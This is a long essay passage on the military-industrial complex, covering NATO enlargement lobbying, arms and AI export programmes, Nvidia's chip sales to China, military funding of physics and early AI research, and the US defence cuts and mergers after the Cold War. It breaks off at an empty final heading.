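Accounts of the campaign often give its cost as $51 million, a figure from the *New York Times*. Democracy Now!'s *Growing Opposition Stalls NATO Expansion* says that contractors spent the full amount to win the Senate's approval, and the Brown University News Bureau says that they spent it over two years, "mainly" on NATO. Both are probably wrong, because companies must report their total lobbying costs and the subjects they lobbied on, but not how much they spent on each subject. Over two years, $51 million is about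 $6.4 million a quarter, roughly what Lockheed alone spent on all its lobbying in early 2009.

### Whether industry drove enlargement

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1990–92 | Officials under George H. W. Bush begin to favour enlargement |
| January 1994 | Clinton says in Prague that the question is only when and how NATO will enlarge |
| November 1994 | Republicans, whose platform called for faster enlargement, win Congress |
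| 1996 | Jackson and others form the committee |
| July 1997 | NATO invites Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic |
| April 1998 | The Senate approves their membership by 80 votes to 19 |
| March 2003 | Poland signs the financing for 48 Lockheed F-16 fighters |

The US decided in principle to enlarge NATO at least two years before the committee existed. The political scientist Goldgeier (2016) notes that when Clinton took office in 1993, the Central Europeans were already asking to join for their own security, but few in the West supported them. Clinton made his promise in Prague a year later. Shifrinson (2020) finds in *Eastbound and down* that the Bush administration had already supported enlargement because it wanted to preserve American dominance in Europe after the Cold War.

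Clinton's officials still disagreed about whether to offer a few countries full membership quickly or many countries a slower, phased approach. In *How to Enlarge NATO* (2019), the historian Mary Sarotte uses declassified documents to study their debate. She attributes the choice of the faster option to Russian missteps, pressure from Central and Eastern European leaders and, above all, the Republican win of 1994. Contractors are not among the main causes she names. Ronald Asmus, who worked on the policy at the State Department, gave most of the credit to Central European leaders and American officials in his history, *Opening NATO's Door* (2002). He is a less independent witness, because he was co-chairman of Jackson's committee by February 2003, according to SourceWatch's *U.S. Committee on NATO*.

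Companies might have lobbied privately before 1996, or influenced the Republican platform through the think tanks that helped shape it. Either claim would need separate evidence, because the campaign we know about came too late to support it.

Lobbying could have mattered more in the Senate, which had to approve the new members by a two-thirds vote. Rosner (2019), in *Winning Congressional and Public Support for NATO Enlargement*, recalls that a Democratic president was asking a Republican Senate for approval, the same combination that had defeated the Treaty of Versailles. Supporters of enlargement had reason to worry, since the Senate rejected a nuclear test ban treaty a year later, in 1999. But fifteen senators would have had to change sides to defeat enlargement in 1998. The Senate also rejected proposals to make the new members join the European Union first and to pause further enlargement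 for three years, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Russia at Center of U.S. NATO Debate* (1998). The committee may have kept opposition from growing, but contractors' money probably didn't decide a vote with that margin.

In *Why Big Business Strongly Backed NATO Expansion*, Magstadt (1998) predicted that American contractors would benefit most and soonest from enlargement. They gained less than they had hoped. Hungary and the Czech Republic leased Swedish fighters, and only Poland bought American ones. According to Evans, in *Bruce Jackson*, Poland's purchase depended on a $5.5 billion financing deal that the US government guaranteed. Jackson had left Lockheed before he testified to the Senate in April 2003 in favour of admitting seven more countries, so his support for enlargement evidently didn't depend on his salary there.

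Contractors seem to have supported, and profited from, a policy of NATO enlargement that presidents and Central European governments had already chosen. Opponents in the Senate warned that enlargement would damage relations with Russia, but contractors had almost nothing to lose if it did, because Russia was not going to buy their weapons.

### Foreign orders and idle factories

When the Pentagon cut its orders in the 1990s, foreign sales kept some production lines open. Lockheed delivered its last F-16 to the US Air Force in 2005 but still builds the aircraft for other countries. Boeing's F-15 line survived on orders from customers such as Saudi Arabia and Qatar until the Air Force started buying a new version in 2020. A foreign order can therefore keep a line open as Kurth's follow-on contract does, without Congress voting to fund it.

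The Pentagon benefits from foreign sales too. Suppose a factory costs $1 billion a year to keep open, however many aircraft it builds. If the Air Force buys 20 aircraft a year, the price of each must cover $50 million of that cost. If foreign customers buy another 30, each covers only $20 million. So officials who want cheaper aircraft for their own forces have a reason to help the company sell abroad.

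In a government-run sale, the foreign government sends its request to Washington. The State Department must approve it, Congress receives notice of large sales and can object, and the Pentagon then buys the weapons from the company on the customer's behalf. The US government may also lend the customer the money. In 1995, after seven years of lobbying by contractors and their trade associations, it set up a programme that could guarantee up to $15 billion of loans for arms exports. Lending under an older programme shifted towards countries that hoped to join NATO, whose share rose from nothing in 1996 to 61% of $657 million in 1998. Jack Matlock, a former ambassador to Moscow, said that if American taxpayers paid for the new members' weapons, this would be "a direct subsidy to the arms industry".

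Multinational Monitor's *Spending Millions, Making Billions* (1998) compared Boeing and McDonnell Douglas's $7.8 billion of foreign military sales with their $1.3 million of campaign spending, and called the sales a return on that money. But foreign governments had their own reasons to buy, so most of the sales might have happened without the campaign spending. The State Department reported that government-run arms sales reached $117.9 billion in fiscal year 2024, up from $80.9 billion the year before. Russia's invasion of Ukraine explains much of the recent demand from Europe.

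### The American AI export programme

The government now promotes AI abroad with similar tools. An executive order of July 2025 created a programme to sell complete packages of American AI to other countries. The rules (Federal Register, 2026) require each group of companies to cover five layers: hardware, data, models, security and applications. At least 51% of the hardware's value should normally come from the United States, and no member may come from a "country of concern", a category that includes China. American officials then offer the approved packages to foreign buyers. The companies may get faster reviews of their export licences, help from diplomats and referrals for federal loans, but the government guarantees none of this.

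The Commerce Department received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). It approved the first 33 groups in November. A further phase opened on 30 November and lets companies apply for help with a single deal without offering all five layers, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026).

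Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the government planned to include OpenAI and Anthropic among these "national champions". If it did include Anthropic, the Commerce Department would be promoting to foreign governments a company the Pentagon still calls a supply chain risk.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the programme should serve foreign policy and not just approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. Deals in countries that were seriously considering Chinese suppliers would support the government's case, while deals in countries that already bought American technology would suggest that the government was mainly doing the companies' marketing.

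Permission to buy chips may matter more than promotion. In November 2026 the Commerce Department (2026) agreed to let Qatar receive up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for its national AI company and 200,000 for data centres that American companies run in Qatar. In return, Qatar accepted rules on security and on who may use the chips. As with an arms sale, the seller's government must approve the deal and can attach conditions that last for years.

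The labs also deal with foreign governments directly. In May 2025 OpenAI began offering to help countries build data centres in coordination with the US government, and announced the first such project in the United Arab Emirates. A Qatari state fund invested in Anthropic that September. These ties give the labs an interest in good relations between the US and the Gulf states, and a reason to present their products as the alternative to China's.

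### Selling chips to the rival

Nvidia, the largest American company in AI, designs most of the chips that train advanced models, and the United States has restricted their export to China since 2022. In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the H200, an older but still powerful chip, and in January the Commerce Department began to judge applications case by case instead of presuming denial. The change followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The head of export controls later pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

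Beijing then blocked most of the chips because it wanted Chinese companies to use domestic processors. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended in October. On 17 November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

By then a scandal had weakened the company in Washington. Huang resigned on 12 November after admitting to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, but he returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Beijing has denied trying to spy on him. On 16 November, the day it named the export groups, the Commerce Department also published stricter rules on chips. In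 early December 2026 the position was this:

- **Sales to China:** The department can license H200s under the January conditions. These include a US test of the chips and a limit on shipments of half the number sold to American customers. The administration never agreed to Nvidia's request to sell its newer Blackwell chips.
- **Chinese use of foreign data centres:** Exporters need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).
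- **Countries where smuggling is a concern:** Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the recipient is an American company that reports on them. This comes from Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), which adds that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule.

Congress may go further. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China* that three bills to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment had received the last committee chairman's approval for inclusion in the annual defence bill, but were not yet law. A year earlier Nvidia, with White House support, had got a similar measure removed. That measure, the Gain AI Act, would have given American customers the first chance to buy advanced chips. Its sponsor,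 Senator Jim Banks, says Nvidia spent $5 million fighting him.

### Who gains from confrontation

While Nvidia lobbied for permission to sell its advanced chips to China, Anthropic asked the government for tighter export controls. In January 2026 Amodei compared selling such chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Amazon and Microsoft, which buy large quantities of chips from Nvidia, supported the Gain AI Act. These positions match the companies' interests.

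| Seller | Sales to the rival | Likely gain from confrontation | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| American arms maker | None | Orders from Washington and its allies | Very little |
| Nvidia | Billions of dollars when both governments allow them | Government help with sales to allies | The Chinese market |
| OpenAI or Anthropic | Almost none | More chips for itself, fewer for Chinese competitors | Very little |

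Industry therefore does not always gain from confrontation. A company's interest depends on whether the rival country is a customer or a source of competitors. In this respect the labs are closer to the arms makers than to Nvidia, so Nvidia's lobbying is better evidence against a single complex that includes all AI companies than against a narrower coalition of the government and the labs.

A company that profits from a policy may support it for other reasons. Anthropic's leaders say they fear what an authoritarian government would do with powerful AI, and chip controls would reduce that risk as well as help the company's sales. A lab's support for restrictions that cost it money is better evidence of its motives. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership, even outside China, and expected to lose hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. That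 is some evidence of conviction, although the company was growing so fast that it could afford the loss.

Nvidia's interest in China could also prove weaker than its lobbying suggests. The bank Jefferies forecast that the November rules might cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia expected no effect, because other customers were waiting for every chip it could make. While that shortage lasts, losing the Chinese market costs Nvidia little, so the company has less reason to use its political influence to reopen it.

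Even if Nvidia fought hard to sell to China, it would not be an ally for advocates of restraint. Its sales might ease the rivalry by giving each country something to lose from a break in relations, but they would also give both countries more computing power to race with. Huang defended the sales as a way for America to beat its Chinese competitors, and opponents of the sales defend the ban on the same grounds.

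## Military money and university science

During the Cold War, universities as well as arms companies came to depend on the Pentagon. Since the 1980s, historians of physics have argued about whether military funding changed what scientists studied or only how much research they could do. The force of Eisenhower's warning about federally funded science depends partly on the answer.

### Redirection or growth

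According to figures from Smithsonian historian Paul Forman, cited in Kaiser's lecture slides *Physics in the 20th Century* (2020), military sources supplied 96% of the money for academic physics research in 1949 and 98% in 1954. Shares this high probably include money from the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that made the country's nuclear weapons but also paid for particle accelerators with no military use. Across all fields, defence received about 80% of federal research and development money for most of the 1950s, but closer to half by the mid-1960s, when spending on space had grown. Medical researchers relied much more on the civilian National Institutes of Health.

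Forman argued in a 1987 article that this money had distorted physics. The sponsors chose which work to support, and the field moved towards devices and techniques that the armed forces could use. Physicists still felt free because sponsors rarely told them what to conclude. Forman's main example was quantum electronics, the physics behind the laser. Charles Townes of Columbia University thought of the maser, the laser's forerunner, in 1951, while leading a Navy committee on how to generate shorter radio waves.

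In *Cold war and hot physics*, the historian Daniel Kevles replied that physics had grown without losing anything identifiable. He argued that military patronage helped particle physics as well as microelectronics and made the field more diverse. He also objected that the word "distortion" implies a purer physics that would have developed without the armed forces. Physicists had always depended on somebody's money, and nobody can say what they would have studied without a patron.

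Both historians could be right. Suppose a country has 100 physicists, 20 of whom work on problems that interest the military. Military money then raises the total to 300, and half of them work on such problems. The military share has risen from 20% to 50%, as Forman would expect, but the number of physicists working on everything else has also risen, from 80 to 150. Forman's claim would be more troubling if a civilian sponsor would have paid for the same 300 physicists and let them choose their own problems, and much less so if no such sponsor existed.

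Eisenhower cut military research in 1953, and universities scaled down their programmes, according to a history published by the optics society Optica. Boston University closed its optics laboratory, and the United States produced only 500 to 600 physics doctorates a year through the 1950s. Money for physics rose quickly after Sputnik. These changes are some evidence for Kevles's view that military money largely determined the size of the field. To test whether it also determined the field's direction, a historian could compare American physicists with those in countries that had little military research money, such as Japan. If the two groups chose similar problems, the sponsor's preferences mattered less than Forman thought, although physicists abroad may have taken their problems from American journals.

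Researchers' descriptions of their work are a poor guide to its military uses. In 1969 Stanford students collected descriptions of about a hundred Pentagon contracts at their university. Professors described broad scientific questions, while the military officials who supervised the same contracts described a narrower set of weapons uses. The Army's chief scientist told the students that basic research, "like beauty, is in the eye of the beholder". Leslie (1993) recounts this in *The Cold War and American Science*, a history of MIT and Stanford.

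### The protests at MIT and Stanford

MIT held $117 million in government research contracts during the Second World War, more than any other university, and was still the Pentagon's largest university contractor in the late 1960s. Stanford was a much smaller contractor. It had $16.4 million in military contracts in 1969, fourth among universities, but its affiliate, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), had another $28.7 million. Stanford had founded SRI in 1946 to do research for local industry. Commercial clients did not pay enough, so a new director pursued military work, and by 1965 about 64% of SRI's revenue came from the armed forces.

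Rebecca Lowen's *Creating the Cold War University* (1997) shows that Stanford's leaders sought outside funding without the state forcing them to. They started in the 1930s, mainly with industry, and the engineering dean Frederick Terman later built departments around subjects that would attract military contracts. Other universities may have changed less, since CHSTM, a consortium for the history of science, contrasts Stanford and MIT with Michigan, where researchers worked more closely with business.

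The Vietnam War made this money controversial. On 4 March 1969, scientists at MIT stopped research for a day to discuss its misuse. In April, Stanford students occupied a military electronics laboratory for nine days. Within a week of their leaving, the faculty senate effectively banned classified research on campus. A committee of faculty and students wanted to sell SRI with a ban on work such as chemical weapons research, while a radical minority wanted Stanford to take control of SRI and change what it did. The trustees instead decided to separate SRI from the university with no restrictions. When another Stanford laboratory closed that autumn, 25 of its staff moved to SRI and took $800,000 of contracts with them.

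Protesters at MIT focused on its Instrumentation Laboratory, founded by Charles Stark Draper, which designed guidance systems for submarine missiles and the Apollo spacecraft. MIT separated from the laboratory in 1973, and the laboratory continued its missile work as an independent company. MIT kept the Lincoln Laboratory, which also works mainly for the Pentagon.

The protests further distanced the universities from weapons research but, like Google's departure from Project Maven, did little to reduce that research. They may even have weakened outside control of it, because a university that owned SRI could have restricted its work.

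### The Mansfield Amendment

Congress also reacted in 1969, when Senator Mike Mansfield secured a clause in the annual defence bill that barred the Pentagon from paying for research without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". According to GAO's *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, the armed services applied the clause by reviewing about 6,600 basic research projects and disqualified 434. The disqualified projects funded that year accounted for $8.8 million, about 2% of the year's research funds.

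The Navy dropped a 14-year study of tooth decay because most sailors did not serve long enough to benefit. The Air Force disqualified 26 of its 27 nuclear physics projects, on which it had spent about $12 million. This supports Kevles, since the Air Force had evidently been paying for physics it could not connect to any particular task. But the test left room for interpretation. Air Force reviewers rejected 88 astronomy projects, and a senior official reinstated 73 of them because they might help with communications and surveillance. The Navy told its reviewers to identify projects that failed the test but could pass with a revised title or revised statement of aims.

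Congress relaxed the rule a year later, so that a project needed only a potential relationship to a military function. The government also asked for a larger budget for the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian sponsor of university research, partly so that the NSF could take over good projects the Pentagon had dropped.

### The Pentagon and early AI

The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) disqualified none of its projects under the amendment, but the amendment still affected its support for AI. AI research had started with private money. In 1955 the Rockefeller Foundation agreed to give $7,500 for the Dartmouth College summer workshop that launched the field, and researchers from IBM and Bell Laboratories took part. IBM then lost interest, and an internal company report around 1960 opposed broad support for AI. From 1962 ARPA turned a few small projects into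 a large field, mainly at MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). For more than a decade, leading researchers could mostly choose their own problems.

The Mansfield Amendment was meant to keep the military out of academic science, but it pushed the AI research that ARPA still funded closer to military needs. By 1969 an ARPA manager had begun to divide AI into formal programmes, and the amendment then required his office to justify the work by its military use. Funding for the three main universities hardly fell, but ARPA asked for more interim reports and practical results. After a sceptical British report in 1973 and a similar American review, ARPA moved money away from robotics. SRI, which had built a well-known robot called Shakey, was among those that lost funding.

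In 1983 the agency, by then called DARPA, announced the Strategic Computing Program, on which it planned to spend $1 billion over ten years. The program was to produce a driverless vehicle for the Army, a pilot's assistant for the Air Force and a battle management system for the Navy.

| Federal money for AI research | 1984 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $106 million | $274 million |
| Share spent on applied work | 58% | 69% |
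| Basic research | $44 million | $86 million |
| Pentagon's share of basic research | 73% | 59% |

Applied work took a larger share, but spending on basic research also nearly doubled, much as in the example of the 300 physicists. Officials classified the programme as applied somewhat arbitrarily, so small changes in these shares mean little.

DARPA's effect on research methods may have lasted longer. From the mid-1980s it tested competing speech recognition systems every year on the same material, and researchers everywhere quickly adopted whatever did best. Critics thought this narrowed the range of ideas, although an earlier DARPA programme at Carnegie Mellon had produced one of the most successful approaches. That approach relied on statistics instead of rules of grammar and was far from the mainstream at the time.

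### Whether military research crowds out private research

If the supply of engineers is fixed, military research could take them away from companies. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) tested this in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, using data on 26 industries in rich countries over 23 years and on French companies from 1980 to 2015. Because governments may fund industries that are already growing, the economists used changes in each country's total military research spending, which mostly follow wars, elections and terrorist attacks, and assigned them to industries in fixed proportions. If aerospace always gets 40% of the money and textiles 1%, a rise of $100 million predicts $40 million more for aerospace and $1 million more for textiles. They then checked whether private research also rose more in aerospace.

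When government-funded research rose by 10%, companies in the same industry spent 5% to 6% more of their own money on research. In American aerospace in 2002, $3.0 billion of military research led to about $1.9 billion of extra private research, or 64 cents for each public dollar. But the one-third increase in US military research after the attacks of 11 September 2001 raised the economy's yearly productivity growth by only about 0.005 percentage points.

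The economists note that they did not compare military research with other public research, so civilian funding might do as well or better. Their method could also miss some crowding out. If aerospace companies hire engineers from makers of farm machinery, comparing the two industries could make the transfer look like growth. The result makes Forman's concern more serious for industry, because companies put their own money into the fields the military chooses.

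### Companies as patrons

In the 1960s, American computer scientists depended mainly on the federal government, which supplied the vast majority of university research money in the field. AI researchers today often depend on companies as well. According to Stanford's 2025 AI Index, industry produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models released in 2024, although universities still wrote more of the most-cited papers. In Epoch AI's database of supercomputers, companies owned about 80% of the computing power in 2025, up from 40% in 2019. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of new AI doctorates took jobs in industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004.

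The companies also support academics directly. In March 2025 OpenAI promised $50 million in grants, computing and access to its models to 15 research institutions. The main public remedy for academics' shortage of computing power, the NSF's pilot of a National AI Research Resource, also depends partly on donations. It began in 2024 with contributions of $30 million from Nvidia and $20 million from Microsoft.

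This dependence can shape research without anybody asking for a particular result. An academic can easily study how a released model answers questions, but needs the lab's permission to study how it trains its newest model or what an unreleased one can do. A company may also suspend the account of someone who probes its model for dangerous behaviour. In 2024 several hundred researchers and others signed a letter asking AI companies to protect good-faith testers from suspension and lawsuits.

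Federal money could balance the companies' influence, but it has become less reliable. The NSF cancelled more than 1,500 grants in 2025, and the White House asked Congress to cut the agency's budget for fiscal year 2026 by more than half. Congress cut the budget by only about 3%, to $8.75 billion. A researcher who has seen colleagues lose grants may still find a company's offer safer.

### The Genesis Mission

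While seeking these cuts, the administration launched a large programme for AI in science, the Genesis Mission. Trump's executive order of 24 November 2025 directs the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers and scientific data in one platform for training AI models and automating research. The department took over most of the Atomic Energy Commission's work and runs 17 national laboratories, three of which design or maintain nuclear weapons. In December 2025 it announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Nvidia.

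The order named priority fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors. If budgets for other fields shrink while these grow, Forman's argument will apply more strongly than it did to physics in the 1950s, when funding grew for nearly every field. The programme could also do much good, since the laboratories hold data that companies lack and have scientists who can judge whether a model's results are correct.

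Universities are also seeking this role. Pyati wrote *How Universities Shaped Artificial Intelligence to Support National Defense* for the association of leading research universities, which now publicises its members' contributions to the Pentagon's priority technologies. Students occupied a laboratory over the same kind of contribution in 1969, but the association wants Congress to fund research, so it has good reason to advertise this work.

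### Who could judge AI risk independently

Scientists funded by the military have sometimes contradicted their sponsors. Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, physicists who had worked on nuclear weapons, published a detailed critique of missile defence in *Scientific American* in 1968. They knew the subject through government-funded work, and they were free to criticise the missile defence programme because neither's career depended on it. Government advisers had less protection. Richard Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1973, after some members had publicly opposed his plans for missile defence and a supersonic airliner.

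A university AI researcher with a permanent post is in a similar position to Bethe, except that Bethe could estimate on paper how decoys would defeat an interceptor, and nobody can work out on paper what an unreleased model will do. Researchers would need access to the model itself, enough computing power to test it, and the right to publish without the company's approval, subject to limits on dangerous details.

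The national laboratories have the computers and classified knowledge needed for some tests of AI models. Energy Department specialists have worked with Anthropic to check whether Claude reveals information useful for building nuclear weapons, which no university could safely do. But the department is also responsible for making the Genesis Mission succeed. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest when it both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. In 1974, Congress split it up and gave regulation to a separate body.

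Nonprofit testers avoid that conflict, but many rely on a few wealthy donors, and they also depend on the labs for access. The British government's AI Security Institute has public money and its own technical staff, and no American president can close it. But it tests American models before release under voluntary agreements, so a company that disliked its findings could stop cooperating.

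## The fall in US military spending after the Cold War

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 is the closest thing to a test of the theory that the military-industrial complex set American military spending. It removed the enemy but left the armed services, the arms makers and their allies in Congress in place, so if the theory is right, total spending should have held up.

### How far spending fell

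The budget and troop numbers below come from the Department of Defense's *National Defense Budget Estimates for FY 2025* (2024), and the job numbers come from the FY 2002 edition (2001). Dollar amounts are in fiscal year 2025 prices. Budget authority is the legal power Congress grants to commit money, and procurement is the part of it that buys weapons and equipment.

| Fiscal year | Budget authority | Procurement | Active-duty troops | Arms industry jobs |
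|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $799 billion | $235 billion | 2.21 million | 2.98 million |
| 1987 | $744 billion | $183 billion | 2.24 million | 3.63 million |
| 1990 | $706 billion | $167 billion | 2.14 million | 3.12 million |
| 1993 | $601 billion | $101 billion | 1.78 million | 2.62 million |
| 1996 | $536 billion | $78 billion | 1.54 million | 2.21 million |
| 1998 | $516 billion | $80 billion | 1.47 million | 2.18 million |
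| Fall from the highest year shown to 1998 | 35% | 66% | 34% | 40% |

The arms industry lost more than 1.4 million jobs in eleven years. Procurement spending, which goes most directly to arms makers, fell by two-thirds, while the cost of operating and maintaining the forces fell by only 12% between 1985 and 1998. A coalition that controlled policy would have been unlikely to let its corporate members lose the most.

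Procurement was also the easiest spending to cut for a while, because the Pentagon had just bought so much equipment. *Eliminating Excess Defense Production*, a 1997 essay in Issues in Science and Technology by the MIT political scientists Harvey Sapolsky and Eugene Gholz, estimated that the US had 16,000 main battle tanks, while the Army's heavy divisions and the Marines needed about 2,100, plus some for reserves, training and replacements. With stocks like these, the Pentagon could postpone orders for years without weakening the forces much.

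The decline of the Soviet threat doesn't fully explain the timing of the cuts. By the start of fiscal year 1990 in October 1989, a month before the Berlin Wall opened, procurement had already gone through 43% of its eventual fall, and the whole budget more than a quarter. Relations with Moscow had improved after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, but the first cuts were probably due more to the budget deficit, which Congress passed a law to reduce in December 1985.

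### What Congress cut and what it kept

In January 1991 Defence Secretary Dick Cheney cancelled the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft for the Navy's carriers that was far over budget and behind schedule. The contractors, McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics, had not yet flown one, so Congress had no working production line to defend. Cheney also cut the Air Force's planned purchase of B-2 stealth bombers from 132 to 75, and in 1992 President George H. W. Bush cut it to 20. Three years later Congress added money in the hope of buying more, but President Clinton used it to convert a test aircraft into the twenty-first B-2.

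The Navy planned to buy 29 Seawolf attack submarines, designed to hunt the newest Soviet submarines, but bought only three. Bush wanted to stop at one. Congress insisted on a second, and the Clinton administration backed a third, largely to keep the Electric Boat shipyard in Connecticut working until the next class of submarine was ready.

Cheney failed to cancel the V-22, a Marine aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. He tried in 1989, arguing that helicopters could do the job for less money, but Congress restored the funding every year, and the administration gave way in 1992, an election year. Bell built the V-22 in Texas and Boeing in Pennsylvania, and the Marines wanted it, so the whole iron triangle supported it, unlike the F-22 in 2009. The V-22 entered service in 2007, and the armed forces have since bought more than 400. Whether Cheney was right is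 still unsettled, because the V-22 flies faster and farther than a helicopter, but its crashes have killed more than 60 people.

Other presidents avoided such fights by buying the same weapons more slowly. According to *The Myths of the Last Supper* (Mullins, 2025), a paper by a former Pentagon adviser, the Reagan administration refused to cancel any programmes when the budget began to fall and extended their timelines instead. The Clinton administration did the same and revived some programmes that Bush had tried to end.

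Local interests lost more often over military bases, because Congress had limited its own power to block closures. From 1988, an independent commission drew up a list of closures for each round, and Congress could only accept or reject the list as a whole, so no member could save a single base by trading votes. Four rounds, the last in 1995, closed 97 major bases. Clinton then asked for more rounds, but Congress refused.

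Decisions about factories had no similar protection. When Sapolsky and Gholz wrote, seven production lines were still making military aircraft and six private yards were building large warships. In 1995 the Navy decided to build all its submarines at Electric Boat. Newport News, a rival yard in Virginia, lobbied against the decision, and a year later Congress gave the yard a submarine contract over the Navy's objections. Smaller firms had less protection. Mullins reports that between 1990 and 2001 the number of contractors' munitions facilities fell from 163 to 69. Political influence seems to have affected who bore the cuts more than the size of the cuts.

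Sapolsky and Gholz feared that this would leave research short of money, because funds spent keeping old production lines open could not pay for new ideas. But spending on research and development fell by only 15% between 1985 and 1998, while procurement fell by 66%. Much of the research and development money went to developing particular weapons, such as the F-22, so it also prepared for the next round of orders.

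### The Last Supper and the mergers

The US military budget had already fallen by a quarter when Defense Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, hosted arms executives for dinner at the Pentagon in 1993. Norm Augustine, the head of Martin Marietta, who attended, named the dinner the Last Supper. By his account, Perry showed a graph of how many companies there were and explained that the budget could not support them all. Perry would not choose which companies survived, but he encouraged them to merge and offered public money to help.

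Under the subsidy, a merged company could use its existing contracts to charge the Pentagon for part of the cost of closing plants, moving machinery and paying severance, on the theory that lower overheads would later make weapons cheaper. Critics called the policy "payoffs for layoffs", and Congress came close to ending it for fiscal year 1997.

Mullins argues that most of the mergers that produced today's small number of large contractors would have happened without the dinner, which many accounts blame for them. Foreign competition and debt had weakened the industry since the 1970s. A 1989 study she cites estimated that the number of companies supplying the Pentagon in key sectors fell from 118,489 to 38,007 between 1982 and 1987, when the budget was near its peak. In 1992 a Bush official had already told executives that mergers were inevitable. In a statistical study, Nayantara Hensel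 found that defence mergers followed mergers in the rest of the economy more closely than they followed military spending. The mergers are therefore poor evidence of a plan between government and industry, although Mullins accepts that official encouragement sped them up and may have spared some of them an antitrust challenge.

The mergers also closed fewer factories than the subsidy's supporters had hoped. After Lockheed, Martin Marietta and Loral merged, their aircraft lines in California, Texas and Georgia all stayed open. All nine plants where Northrop, Grumman and Vought had made aircraft structures also survived their merger. In *Restructuring the U.S. Defense Industry*, Gholz and Sapolsky blamed the surplus capacity on "Congress's pork barrel instincts". They argued that because most of the subsidy went to the companies, workers and mayors still had strong reasons to lobby against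 closures. They proposed buying out the workers and towns as well, much as the government paid its own civilian staff up to $25,000 to leave. The buyouts would have been a large one-time expense, but they would have ended the yearly cost of keeping unneeded production lines open.

A defense industry with fewer companies may have more political influence because each company keeps a larger share of the gains from lobbying. Suppose a $10 million campaign would persuade Congress to place orders that earn the whole industry $100 million in profit. A company with 5% of the business would gain only $5 million, so it wouldn't pay for the campaign itself. If mergers raised its share to 20%, it would gain $20 million and pay for the campaign. Mergers also weakened the Pentagon's bargaining power. Georgetown Law's *A Practical Policy Agenda for the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* argues that the industry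 is too concentrated and recommends that the government buy in ways that preserve its leverage after it has signed a contract.

In *Defense Monopoly*, Sapolsky and Gholz disagreed that concentration itself was the danger, because they thought the companies' political leverage already stopped the market from deciding which plants survived, however many companies there were. The F-22 partly supports their view. By 2009 Lockheed was large enough to give up the F-22 for the sake of the F-35, whereas a smaller company that made only the F-22 would have kept fighting for it.

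### Arms control while the complex was strong

Governments also agreed to limit weapons while the arms industry was thriving, as in the ABM Treaty of 1972. Three other examples show what such limits required.

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both superpowers the year before, and parents were worried about radioactive fallout in milk. Edward Teller testified against the treaty, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted it after Kennedy promised to continue testing underground, maintain the weapons laboratories and stay ready to resume tests in the air. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, so the weapons laboratories lost very little.

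In 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of weapons, intermediate-range missiles, even though arms industry employment had just peaked at 3.6 million. The United States destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846. Reagan had proposed abolishing these missiles in 1981, when few people expected Moscow to agree, and Gorbachev's concessions made it awkward to refuse. Reagan's record of opposing earlier treaties protected him from the charge of weakness, and each side could inspect the other's bases. Contractors lost little because the treaty covered only missiles launched from land. General Dynamics, for example, could go on making a version of its cruise missile for ships and submarines.

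In September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, Bush announced that the United States would withdraw nearly all its short-range nuclear weapons from foreign bases and ships. Gorbachev responded with similar cuts eight days later. Bush wanted to give the Soviet leadership a reason to secure its own short-range weapons while it still could. He acted without a treaty, which would have needed a Senate vote, so opponents had no time to organise. General Colin Powell, who chaired the Joint Chiefs, already doubted that the Army's nuclear artillery was useful.

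In each case, the military's leaders agreed to the limit, which left most of the industry's business intact. The military-industrial complex does not seem to have had a veto over arms control, but these cases do not show that it would have accepted a limit that closed its main production lines, because no agreement of the period required that.

### What kept the floor so high

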